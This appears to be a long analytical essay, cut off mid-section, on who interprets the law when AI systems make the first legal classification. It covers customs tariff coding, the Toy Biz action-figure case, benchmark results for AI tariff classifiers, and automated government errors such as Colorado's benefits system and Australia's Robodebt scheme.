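# When an AI system is the first reader of a legal rule, who interprets it

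## What does it take to put a product or an act into a legal category?

Legal classification is the matching of a particular thing, person or act to a class that a legal text defines. For example, a customs officer classifies a shipment as footwear, a benefits official classifies a claimant as a carer, and an inspector assigns a machine to a safety class. Each class is a regulatory category with legal consequences, such as a duty rate, a payment or a ban. AI systems now often make the first match before any official has looked at the case, which makes it unclear who is interpreting the law. Customs is a good place to study this problem because the categories, the rules for choosing among them and the disputes over them are all public.

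### The Harmonized System and its rules

Most of the world's customs authorities classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of product categories that the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, maintains and revises about every five years. *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (Grainger, 2024) reports that over 200 countries base their codes on it. Each pair of digits narrows the category. The first two give the chapter (09 covers coffee, tea and spices), four give the heading (0901 is coffee), and six give the subheading (0901.21 is roasted coffee that has not been decaffeinated). The first six digits are the same everywhere, and each country or customs union then adds its own. The European Union, for example, uses its extra digits to separate tyres for civil aircraft, which enter duty-free, from other aircraft tyres, which are charged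 4.5 percent. Small differences in a code can be worth a lot of money. Unroasted coffee enters the EU duty-free, while roasted coffee is charged 7.5 percent unless it comes from a country with a trade preference.

In principle, every product has exactly one correct code. To find it, whoever classifies the product has to apply six General Rules of Interpretation in order.

Under Rule 1, the reader compares the goods with the words of the four-digit headings and with the notes at the front of each section and chapter. Chapter titles have no legal force, according to the official wording in *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System* (2013), from BAZG, the Swiss customs office. The next rules matter only where the headings and notes leave the question open. Rule 2 classifies an unfinished or unassembled article with the finished one if it already has the finished article's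 "essential character", and it extends a heading for a material to mixtures containing that material. One product can then easily fall under two headings, so Rule 3 sets out how to choose between them. The heading with the more specific description applies first. If that doesn't settle the question, a mixture or set is classified by the component that gives it its essential character. If that doesn't settle it either, the heading that comes last in numerical order applies. Rule 4 puts goods that fit no heading under the heading for the goods they most resemble. Rule 5 covers cases and packaging, so a fitted violin case is normally classified under the violin's code. Once the heading is settled, Rule 6 applies the same process to its subheadings.

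Everyday language is a poor guide to classification. Grainger notes that white chocolate made with cocoa butter but no cocoa is classified as sugar confectionery (heading 1704), not chocolate (1806), and that an electric toothbrush is ordinarily classified as a domestic appliance with a motor, even though another subheading contains the word "toothbrushes". Professionals get codes wrong too. Canada's Auditor General, whom Grainger cites, estimated that 20 percent of the goods entering the country in 2015–16 were misclassified.

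### Toy Biz v. United States

In 1994 the American company Toy Biz imported plastic action figures of Marvel Comics characters from China, including the X-Men, a team of mutants with superhuman powers. Two categories in the US version of the Harmonized System could have applied to them. Heading 9502 covered "Dolls representing only human beings", with a 12 percent duty on figures of this size. Heading 9503, for other toys, had a subheading for "Toys representing animals or non-human creatures (for example, robots and monsters)", with a 6.8 percent duty. The U.S. Customs Service classified the figures as dolls. Toy Biz protested, and Customs headquarters responded with rulings such as *HQ 957603* (1995). A ruling is a written decision in which an authority states which category applies to a described product. Toy Biz then went to the Court of International Trade, the federal court for customs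 disputes, where Judge Judith Barzilay's opinion in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003) ended the case.

The opinion is useful because it lets us separate three tasks that usually happen together: finding the facts, deciding what the words mean, and applying the words to the facts.

The parties took years to settle the facts. In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2000), an earlier opinion in the same case, the court refused to rule for either side because the parties still disagreed about material facts. They later agreed on a list of items. Toy Biz withdrew five characters, including Daredevil and the Punisher, and Customs conceded five others, including Beast and Robot Wolverine. By 2003 nobody disputed what the remaining toys looked like or what children did with them.

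The remaining question was what "representing only human beings" meant. Customs argued that a heading naming a product covers all forms of it, and that American courts had read "doll" broadly for decades, including in a ruling that G.I. Joe was a doll. The Marvel figures had heads, hair, torsos and muscles, as well as a gender and sometimes a nationality. In the agency's view, a few claws or a robotic arm did not make them non-human. Toy Biz answered that "only" means exclusively, and pointed to the Explanatory Notes, the World Customs Organization's commentary on the headings. According to the notes, a toy can count as a non-human creature even if its physical features are predominantly human, as with angels and devils.

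Barzilay sided with Toy Biz on the wording. The G.I. Joe case concerned an older American tariff whose heading for dolls lacked the phrase "representing only human beings", so the case could inform her reading but did not bind her. She then distinguished "represent" from "resemble". Heading 9503 was a residual category for toys that were neither dolls nor wheeled toys, so no toy could belong to both headings. If "represent" meant no more than "resemble", an angel would be a doll under one heading and a non-human creature under the other. She concluded that a doll had to stand for a human being and nothing else. Because the two headings could not overlap, the tie-breaks of Rule 3 did not apply to the action figures.

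Most of the characters were then easy to classify. Under the narrower reading, a single non-human feature was enough, such as Wolverine's claws or Dr. Octopus's four tentacles. Barzilay also relied on the X-Men being known in popular culture as mutants and presented that way on the packaging. But some characters had no non-human feature. Longshot looks like a young man with long blond hair. Kingpin is a very large man in a suit who has no superhuman powers, and for him Barzilay relied on his small head, his huge hands and the "fabled" story he belongs to. She called Mole Man "truly a close call" and refused to consider his purple hair, because pictures on other packages showed it as brown and the answer should not depend on which sample reached the court.

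Toy Biz won on every figure still in dispute but lost on Jumpsie, a battery-powered girl doll with a toy trampoline. It wanted the product classified as a toy set at 6.8 percent, but Barzilay agreed with the agency that, under Rule 3, the doll gave the product its essential character.

Barzilay's opinion is weakest on Kingpin. She conceded that dolls can be caricatures of human beings, and a fat man in a suit looks a good deal like a caricature. Another judge could have adopted her definition word for word and still called him a doll. Customs also had trouble applying the categories. Barzilay noted that it had classified trolls as other toys and a stuffed elf as a doll, and she could not see how it reconciled the two.

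Longshot also shows that the three pieces of work don't stay in order, because whoever writes the description has already taken a view, perhaps without noticing, of what the category is about. If the test is resemblance to a person, the relevant facts are all on the figure's body, but if the test is what the figure represents, the biography on the back of the package becomes evidence. "Plastic male figure, five inches, blond, with knives" would have been a true description of Longshot, but anyone working from it alone would have classified him as a doll.

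### Open texture

Better drafting might have spared Toy Biz some of this trouble, but drafting can't settle every case. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) explained why in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, using a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled cases for people to communicate with it, and that around this core is a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard one and lack others. Neither logic nor the object itself determines whether the word covers a case in the penumbra, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

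In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this property of general words open texture. He gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot eliminate it. They don't know every future combination of facts, and so their aim is partly unformed. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than the convenience of motorists. They had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so there is no past decision about it to discover.

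One can try to avoid this problem by fixing the definition in advance, for example by defining a vehicle as anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself. That definition bans the electric toy car from the park and allows the bicycle, whether or not anyone wanted those results. Hart granted that this makes the rule more predictable, but it also settles future cases "in the dark". Rules of interpretation don't remove the problem either, because they also consist of general words, such as "essential character" in the Harmonized System. For Jumpsie, Customs looked to bulk, weight and value, which the Explanatory Notes list as factors, but someone still had to decide that these were the factors that mattered for a jumping doll.

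Hart wrote that even plain cases, those outside the penumbra, only *seem* to need no interpretation. They are the familiar ones, which keep coming up in similar settings and on which people already agree. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further in his reply to Hart, arguing that an easy case feels easy because we already see what the rule is for. His example was a military truck in perfect working order that some local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, and that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone can fix a rule's core of plain cases.

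Fuller's claim is the easier of the two to dispute, because people often apply words correctly without knowing a rule's purpose. The smaller claim is enough here. A clerk who files a sack of beans under roasted coffee without a second thought is relying on a reading of "roasted" that other people settled earlier. People notice that reading only when somebody ships half-roasted beans.

### Who reads the rule, and in what order

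In the United States, the first reader of the tariff is the importer or a customs broker, a licensed agent who files the papers on the importer's behalf. One of them enters a code on each line of the declaration, and the importer deposits the estimated duty. An importer in doubt can ask for a ruling beforehand. An officer of U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) may then examine the entry and change the code. CBP then fixes the final duty, a step called liquidation. An importer who disagrees has 180 days to protest, and the protest can lead to a ruling from headquarters. If CBP denies the protest, the importer can sue in the Court of International Trade. These readings usually come in this order, but they differ a good deal in legal weight.

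The first reader is the person or system that first matches the facts to a legal category, and so shapes what later readers see. In American customs, this is the importer or broker, or increasingly the software they use. An officer who opens an entry sees lines with a country, a quantity, a value and a tariff code, and has to look for anything more.

Usually no customs officer reviews what an importer declares. The Court of International Trade explained in *AM/NS Calvert LLC v. United States* (2023) that an entry U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) leaves alone for a year becomes final at the rate and amount the importer declared, unless the agency has extended or suspended the deadline. *Declaration of Brandon Lord* (2026), a court statement by the head of CBP's trade programs, describes how the agency's computer system meets that deadline by automatically liquidating, or finalizing,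 entries 314 days after they arrive unless someone intervenes. Lord told the court that CBP cannot review each entry and that the majority liquidate automatically. More than 700,000 were due to do so in a single run at 2 a.m. on Friday, March 6, 2026. Lord gave no exact percentage, and he had reason to stress the workload because he was explaining why the agency could not quickly carry out an order to refund duties, but he made the statement under oath.

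In fiscal 1984, import specialists at the New York seaport and in the Los Angeles district still reviewed about 90 percent of entries, according to GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress. They found errors in 7 percent of the entries they reviewed in New York and 4 percent in Los Angeles. Los Angeles, the busier of the two, handled about 650,000 entries that year, fewer than the 2026 system had lined up for one night. Nationwide, CBP counted more than 38 million entry summaries in fiscal 2024, according to Texas Border Business' *Over $88B in Trade Revenue Collected in FY 2024 Alone*. The agency completed 417 audits that year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*, though one audit can cover many entries.

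CBP checks some entries. The law firm Wiley reported in *US Customs and Border Protection Ramping Up as Trade Enforcement Pressures Mount* (2025) that reviews of classification, value and duties brought in nearly $26 billion in net revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2025. But that revenue could have come from a small share of entries, and an entry that CBP doesn't review keeps the code it was filed with.

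According to a practitioner's account on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, most importers who lose a protest accept the result, and few go to court. Toy Biz did, and its suit was a test case for four others awaiting the outcome. The court battle lasted six years, according to Kidscreen's *Quick Hits* (2003). By the time Barzilay ruled, the United States had abolished the duty on all toys, so the judgment mainly helped Toy Biz recover money it had already paid. An importer with a single container of Kingpins would probably have paid the 12 percent duty rather than go to court.

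## Where do AI systems read the rule first, and how often are they right?

UPS, the American parcel company, is also one of the world's largest customs brokers, and in 2025 it moved most of its routine clearance work to software. AlphaStreet's *United Parcel Service, inc (UPS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records the figures chief executive Carol Tomé gave investors that October. In March, 13,000 packages a day entering the United States needed a customs clearance with duty, and UPS cleared about 21 percent of them without manual intervention. By September, there were 112,000 such packages a day, and UPS cleared 90 percent of them this way. The volume jumped because the law had changed. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* reports that the United States ended duty-free entry for shipments worth $800 or less on August 29.

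People at UPS handled about 10,300 packages a day in March and about 11,200 in September, a rise of 9 percent. Software handled almost all of the increase in volume, with packages that cleared without human intervention rising from about 2,700 a day to 100,800, roughly 37 times as many.

Tomé was describing customs clearance, which requires a value, a country of origin and details of the sender as well as a tariff code. Tomé didn't separate packages whose codes came from the shipper, from an earlier shipment or from a model, so the figure doesn't show how often a model chose the code. Mallory Freeman, who heads data analytics at UPS, told Supply Chain Dive that the company uses AI to make sure imports carry the correct tariff codes. But the 10 percent of packages that needed help weren't necessarily hard to classify. Tomé blamed inexperienced shippers, many of them consumers who had switched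 from national postal services and left out required information. A colleague added that a good portion of these parcels were food, of the kind families send to relatives. The software was stopping parcels with missing data, and nothing Tomé told investors suggests that it also stopped parcels with doubtful codes.

PYMNTS, a trade news site, reworded Tomé's figure as the share "needing no human review". That is a stronger claim, because a package can need review without getting any, and a broker can check a sample of entries after they clear. But once a package has cleared, its code usually won't change. A cheap parcel can now be assigned a tariff code, charged duty and delivered without a broker or an official ever looking at the code.

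### Customs authorities and other users

Customs authorities also use models, but often to identify suspect declarations. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (August 2026) describes a planned "Detective Border" aimed at companies that route goods through a third country to avoid a higher tariff. Its algorithms would compare a shipment's declared origin, route and components with expected patterns, and check whether the supposed producer has the capacity to make the goods. Scanners at ports would compare X-ray images with the declared cargo. CBP officers would then concentrate on the shipments with the highest scores.

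It is hard to tell how much of this exists, because the document is partly a warning to trading partners and switches between the present and future tense. Bloomberg's account, in Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026), describes the system as still in development. The White House is more definite about older tools, saying that CBP already uses AI to select shipments for inspection and scan containers, and has added language models to its risk analysis.

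The main question for the Detective Border is the origin of goods, which is a separate legal category. A pump assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts may or may not count as Vietnamese, depending on how much the work there transformed the parts. The White House concedes that some of the trade that moved out of China after 2018 reflects real changes in production. An algorithm that flags the pump has therefore applied some working version of the legal test before an officer sees the file. The importer's declaration of origin still comes first in the legal process, but the algorithm determines which declarations an officer will examine.

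Other authorities have worked on classification itself. The World Customs Organization has a prototype called BACUDA that suggests six-digit codes. In South Korea, Lee and colleagues worked with the customs service on a model that retrieves past decisions to explain its suggestions. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Korean model placed the right code among its top three suggestions 93.9 percent of the time. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, some of whom work for China's customs administration, built their own classifier for the Chinese tariff.

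Outside customs, a prominent case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. NPR, the American public radio network, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk reviews of new products and features. Some of these reviews are legally required, because a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission obliges Meta to review products for privacy. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks an AI system has identified and the requirements to meet before launch. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and kept human experts for novel and complex ones. The most important decision is therefore whether a case is low-risk or complex, and that depends on answers from the team that wants to launch the product.

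### How a classifier arrives at a code

A classifier of legal text takes a description of a product or act and assigns it a regulatory category. Older classifiers learned from past customs declarations which words tend to go with which codes. Newer ones give a language model the text of the tariff. Zhang and colleagues follow one product through all six steps of their system. The seller offers fifty pieces of "HD hydrogel film for all phones", lists features such as matte, anti-blue-ray and privacy, and gives the material as TPU, a flexible plastic.

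In the first step, the model turns this description into a standard form with entries for material, shape, function and intended use, and leaves out words like "matte" as marketing. The second step searches the tariff's headings and notes by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and returns about forty candidate headings. For the film, these include several for plastic goods and one for telephone parts. In the third step, the model compares the candidates with the standard form, using only the wording of the headings, and keeps about ten.

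At the fourth step, the system applies the legal notes, which can eliminate a heading that looked strong. Three candidates usually remain. Heading 3919 covers self-adhesive plastic film, 3920 covers other plastic film, and 3926 is the residual heading for plastic articles. Under Rule 3, the more specific description takes precedence, so the system picks 3919. At the fifth step, it narrows this to the six-digit code 3919.90, since the film doesn't come in narrow rolls. If the product description is enough to determine the extra national digits, the system adds them. Otherwise it stops at six digits and flags the ambiguity. The last step produces three ranked codes, each with a confidence score, arguments for and against, and quotations from the notes.

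The film example shows how much the classification depends on the first step. The seller never said the film was self-adhesive. The model added that fact, presumably because films for phone screens usually stick, and chose 3919 because of it. The guess was probably right, but an officer who read only the final output would see a careful legal argument and have little reason to notice that its deciding fact was a guess.

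Many systems also search past rulings. Harmonize.ai, a vendor of tariff software, says in *Evidence & Methodology* that its software retrieves similar cases from 73,962 CBP rulings and uses them to set a confidence level. Confidence is high when the evidence points to one chapter, the retrieved rulings closely resemble the product being classified, and one code is clearly ahead of the others. When precedents are few or conflict, confidence is low and the software recommends passing the case to a person. Refusing to classify such cases at all is called abstention.

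Someone has to choose the confidence threshold. If it is high, people review most of the cases and the software saves little work, but if it is low, more wrong codes go through unreviewed. The confidence also depends on resemblance, which can mislead. If an action figure matched fifty dolls in every respect except its claws, the software would find many similar rulings, all about dolls, even though the claws could mean that the figure isn't one.

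IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a policy brief on export controls, argues that AI classification saves no labour if a human has to review it, because checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. That claim seems too strong for a system that quotes the notes it relied on, since finding the right note is a large part of the work. It is about right for the phone film, where a reviewer would have to go back to the seller's description or the product to find the weak point.

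Most of the errors in Zhang and colleagues' test came from choosing between headings. The system got the four-digit heading wrong for 158 of 632 products. In 35 of those cases, the search never found the right heading. In 102, the right heading was still on the shortlist after the model had seen the notes, but the model ranked another heading first. A reviewer who sees only the top answer sees the right heading 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a reviewer who sees all three answers.

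Language models can also return codes that don't exist. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, tested models small enough to run at a container terminal, using the terminal's own cargo descriptions. Before any special training, the best model got six digits right only 31 percent of the time, and invented codes were frequent. The remedy is to store all valid codes as a branching tree and let the model choose only digits that continue a real code. After 09, for example, the next digit can only be 0 or 1, because the headings in that chapter run from 0901 to 0910. The program adds minus infinity to the model's score for every other character, which reduces its probability to zero. The result is always a real code, but it may be for a different product. That mistake is harder to catch than an invented code, which a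 computer can reject by checking the tariff.

### Test scores

*ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, September 2025) presents an open test built from American customs rulings. Both authors work for Flexify.AI, which offers tariff software. They collected 18,731 rulings covering 2,992 ten-digit codes and held back 200 for the test. They used most of the rest to fine-tune (further train) an open model, Llama 3.3, to give a higher probability to the correct code and to a short justification for it. They named this model ATLAS and compared it with general models of the time.

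| Model (2025) | All ten digits correct | First six digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 25.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 without the extra training | 2.1% | 20.7% |

With only 200 cases, chance could move the 40 percent figure by about seven points in either direction. At six digits, ATLAS classified four more products correctly than GPT-5. The training mostly helped with the last four digits, which are specific to the United States. ATLAS also cost less to run, at an estimated 70 cents per thousand products compared with $3.30 for GPT-5.

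The test uses goods from customs rulings, which over-represent products that are hard to classify because importers ask for rulings when they are in doubt. It is also a little unclear how the 200 cases were chosen. The 2025 paper describes them as a random sample, but in a workshop version published in February 2026, Yuvraj and Devarakonda write that they spread the cases across difficult chapters such as machinery and optical instruments. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be for everyday trade.

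Another flaw probably raises these scores. A ruling is a long legal letter, so Yuvraj and Devarakonda had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, turn each one into a short product description. They gave the model the whole ruling, including the correct code, and also asked it to justify that code. A description written by someone who knows the answer tends to include the facts that decide the case and leave out distracting ones, which is help that real importers don't have. IAPS noticed a similar problem when it gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, some sample questions about export controls. The results were promising, but the model sometimes picked up on numbers in a description that matched the thresholds in a particular category.

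These flaws matter when vendors cite the test. Harmonize.ai claims to have classified 193 of the 200 ATLAS cases correctly in January 2026, or 96.5 percent. Its software searched tens of thousands of CBP rulings during the test, and the company doesn't mention removing the 200 that contained the answers. If they were still there, the test mostly measured whether the software could find a document. Looking up rulings is a good way to classify a product that has one, but most products don't. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) had experts classify ordinary goods from an online marketplace and report that the experts very rarely found a related ruling.

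*HSCodeComp* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the final form of a different test built from those goods. The test has 632 products with the sellers' own untidy titles, attributes and photographs, and a panel of 26 specialists supplied the codes. The best system, GPT-5 with search tools and the product photos, got 62.4 percent right at six digits and 46.8 percent at ten. Human experts scored 95.0 percent. The paper came out in July 2026, but the models in it date from 2025.

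GPT-5 without tools did about as well here as on the ATLAS cases, getting 29 percent of the ten-digit codes right here and 25 percent there. Disputed goods may not be much harder for a model to classify than marketplace listings, or they may be harder and the helpful descriptions in ATLAS made up for it. We can't tell which from the scores.

Lan and colleagues also varied the materials available to the best system. Without the tariff rules, its ten-digit score fell from 46.8 to 36.7 percent. Access to past rulings added only 0.3 points, and adding an expert guide to applying the rules lowered the score by three points. They also ran a version of the system up to sixteen times on each product and took the most common answer, which barely helped. So the model's mistakes were mostly not random, and an importer who asks the same model again and gets the same code has learned little about whether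 the code is correct.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran their six-step classifier on the same 632 products with a newer model, Qwen3.6-plus, and got 64.2 percent right at six digits, only slightly better than GPT-5 with tools. When they swapped in a smaller model and changed nothing else, the six-digit code was different for 143 products. The scores date from 2025 and early 2026, and none of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

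### Human error and disagreement

People also make many mistakes, with error rates of 20 percent in Canada and 4 to 7 percent in the American reviews of 1984. Comparing these figures with ATLAS's 40 percent doesn't show that people are far better, because everyday trade is repetitive. An importer who has the right code for roasted coffee can use it every month. HSCodeComp deliberately excludes that repetition by dropping products that share a category and a code with one already in the set.

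*Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024) tested several commercial services on 103 items from American rulings. Avalara's service, in which licensed professionals classify goods with some help from AI, matched the ruling at ten digits on 82 items and took days to weeks. Software from Tarifflo matched 91 and software from Zonos 45. The World Customs Organization's BACUDA matched only 13, even though it had to match just six digits. Judy works for Tarifflo, and a language model extracted the product descriptions from the rulings, as in ATLAS, so the ranking of the companies deserves little trust. But professionals could plausibly miss about one in five disputed items, given how often the parties to a ruling disagree.

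The specialists who labelled HSCodeComp seem much more consistent. A senior expert who had not worked on the original labels reclassified a tenth of the products, and only 2 percent of the codes differed. Zhang and colleagues came to a very different view of the same labels. For the 226 products where their system's code differed from the published six-digit code, they had another language model judge each case from the legal texts and asked a human expert to confirm or overrule its judgment.

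| Verdict | Cases | Share of all 632 products |
|---|---|---|
| The system's code has better support | 96 | 15.2% |
| The published code has better support | 34 | 5.4% |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 | 13.1% |
| Faulty description or label | 13 | 2.1% |

If this is right, roughly one published label in seven is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a 2 percent disagreement rate. But that rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a tenth of the set, about 63 products, and so amounts to a single disagreement. Lan and colleagues had also already excluded the products on which their experts could not agree.

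The audit also has problems. The people who built the system ran it, and the expert saw a model's verdict before giving their own. Some of the published details are inconsistent. In two of the five examples listed as the system's mistakes, the explanation supports the system's answer. One is a bicycle padlock that the system placed in the subheading for padlocks. Zhang and colleagues also report a corrected accuracy of about 85.8 percent, but their own counts give 81.5 percent.

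The exact percentages therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but some of the labels do look wrong. One puts Nike running shoes in a residual subheading, although the subheading for sports footwear names training shoes. The label for the phone film also looks wrong. Its published code is the residual 3926.90, so the answer that Zhang and colleagues use to show their system working properly counts as an error in the system's score.

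For each of the 83 contested products, whoever enters the first code chooses between readings that a competent professional could defend. An HDMI cable, for instance, can be classified with coaxial cables or with other conductors that have connectors, and customs practice differs between countries. A test has to mark one of those answers wrong. If the audit is even roughly right, contested cases outnumber the system's clear mistakes by more than two to one, though whether a past ruling should settle such cases is a separate question.

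## Whose reading of the rule does the system's answer carry?

Other people have already largely determined which code the software picks when several are defensible. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the classifier placed the phone film under self-adhesive plastic film because the language model had added a fact the seller never gave. At least six parties contributed to that answer.

| Contributor | What they settle in a case like the phone film | Who can hold them to account |
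|---|---|---|
| Drafters of the tariff | Self-adhesive film has its own heading | The governments that adopt the tariff |
| Officials who decided earlier cases | How to read "self-adhesive", if the system searches their rulings or learns from them | Importers and courts, but only over the original ruling |
| Developer of the language model | What the model assumes when a description leaves something out | The firms that buy the model |
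| Writer of the instructions | Which words to ignore as marketing, and which legal texts to apply when | The organisation that runs the classifier |
| Whoever sets the review threshold | Whether a person looks at the code before it goes out | The organisation that runs the classifier |
| Seller who describes the product | Which facts the system starts from | The importer, and customs if the description is false |

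If the code is wrong, customs will usually turn to the importer or broker who filed it, even if they made none of these choices. That doesn't settle which of these people the law entitles to decide.

Officials who wrote past rulings can have more influence than they intended. A ruling covers one product, and the importer can challenge it. Once a developer uses it as a training example, it also affects products the official never considered, and a successful challenge doesn't change the model. ATLAS, for example, learned from thousands of American rulings. Suppose someone had trained a similar model in the late 1990s, when Customs held that X-Men figures were dolls. The model would have learned the agency's broad reading of "doll" and, until somebody retrained it, would have kept applying that reading even after Judge Barzilay rejected it in 2003.

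The model's developer is the hardest to hold to account, because the assumption that phone films are adhesive came out of training and probably nobody at the company decided on it. Such assumptions matter a good deal, since many of Zhang and colleagues' tariff codes changed when they swapped the model. The instructions are easier to dispute, because anyone with access can read them. The person who writes them has more room for interpretation when the law is vaguer than a tariff, as with an AI tool that judged which US housing regulations the law requires.

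### From officials to software designers

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases, too little time and rules that leave room for judgment, so they develop routines to cope, and the public experiences those routines as the law. Hupe (2013) writes in *Dimensions of Discretion* that public policies get their "final form and substance" at this level. For example, a customs officer who always treats stuffed elves as dolls has created a policy on elves without anyone formally adopting it.

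In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that street-level officials had vanished from some large agencies. Computers handled individual cases, and the key actors were the system analysts and software designers. They thought the law gained from this, and wrote that technology had "virtually" perfected its implementation. But they asked what to do about the designers' discretion, and how difficult cases could still be treated fairly.

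A designer can exercise discretion without noticing. In 2005, people in Florida had to apply for public assistance online and choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law let such relatives apply. Eligibility workers couldn't help, because the online form was the only way to apply, so whoever wrote the menu had in effect repealed part of the law.

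The American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they turn them into code, and that American administrative law has no good way to catch it. The public can usually comment before an agency makes a general rule, and a person can usually get notice and a hearing when the agency decides their case. A badly encoded rule affects thousands of people, just as a general rule would, but nobody outside the agency sees it or comments on it. Citron argued that hearings don't make up for this, because notices often explain too little and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right.

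Citron's main evidence is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in it. One applied income and asset limits that no law authorised, which denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer. Another excluded phone bills from household expenses. Some errors favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the required twenty hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and staff entered fictitious data to get around its mistakes.

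Citron also writes that programmers "inevitably" alter the rules they encode. Colorado's record can't show that, because a badly run project is weak evidence about a well-run one. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes most of the wrong rules in benefits systems to mistake or inattention, which better testing could reduce. Hart's argument about open texture supports a narrower version of Citron's claim. Where a rule's words leave a case open, code has to treat it one way or the other, so even a careful programmer will sometimes settle a question that the drafters didn't.

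### The case for software

Some people see this as an improvement. According to Citron, supporters of automation argue that a computer interprets a rule the same way in every case. A caseworker can be tired or prejudiced, or can favor friends. Caseworkers' readings didn't have much democratic basis either, since, as Citron acknowledges, the policies that officials make at street level never went through rulemaking procedures.

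Software can also make a misreading easier to find. Citron could count Colorado's wrong rules because the state kept its rules in tables and issued notes when it corrected them. Nobody could make such a list of the habits of caseworkers in 64 counties. This seems to me the best argument for encoding rules. But Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and law behind each decision, so a claimant couldn't easily tell which rule had caused a refusal. A wrong rule could also stay in place long after it was found. The *Denver Post* reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the state corrected the rule in March 2007.

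### Robodebt

Two larger cases show what can happen when a government automates a single wrong reading of a rule. Both involved simple programs that compared records and did arithmetic, without a language model.

The first is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Under the Social Security Act, a person's entitlement to income support depended on what they earned each fortnight. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the program took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the program treated them as having under-reported. They then had to show otherwise or face a demand for repayment.

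Suppose a casual worker earned $26,000 in the busy half of the year, then claimed benefits in the quiet half and truthfully reported no income. Spread over 26 fortnights, the earnings come to $1,000 a fortnight, so the program would have inferred $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. Such cases were common. Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data, described in the university publication ANU Reporter, found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings over the period.

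According to the 2023 report of the royal commission (a public inquiry) into Robodebt, part of which Self-Employed Australia has reposted, officials had previously used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever a person didn't provide other information that the department accepted, and was designed to keep staff out of the process. The formula could be the same, but its result was now treated as evidence of a debt rather than as an estimate that an official and the recipient had agreed on.

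Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

The scheme ran until November 2019, although it had attracted public criticism by the end of 2016. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The government stopped relying on averages only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The same article puts the scheme's total cost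 to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September the government was still preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports.

Robodebt's programmers carried out a reading of the rule that senior people wanted, whereas Citron describes programmers who distort a rule by accident. A government department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the outside reviewer who might have stopped the averaging. It cleared four other people, including the minister at the time, Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

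### Barry v. Lyon

In Michigan, the misreading was in a statute. Federal law denies food assistance to people who are "fleeing to avoid prosecution" for a felony and whom the police are actively seeking. A 2011 Michigan law disqualified anyone with an outstanding felony warrant. That is a much broader group, because a person can have a warrant without running from it or even knowing about it. The same legislation required a program to match benefit recipients against police records, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Barry v. Corrigan*. The program began running in January 2013.

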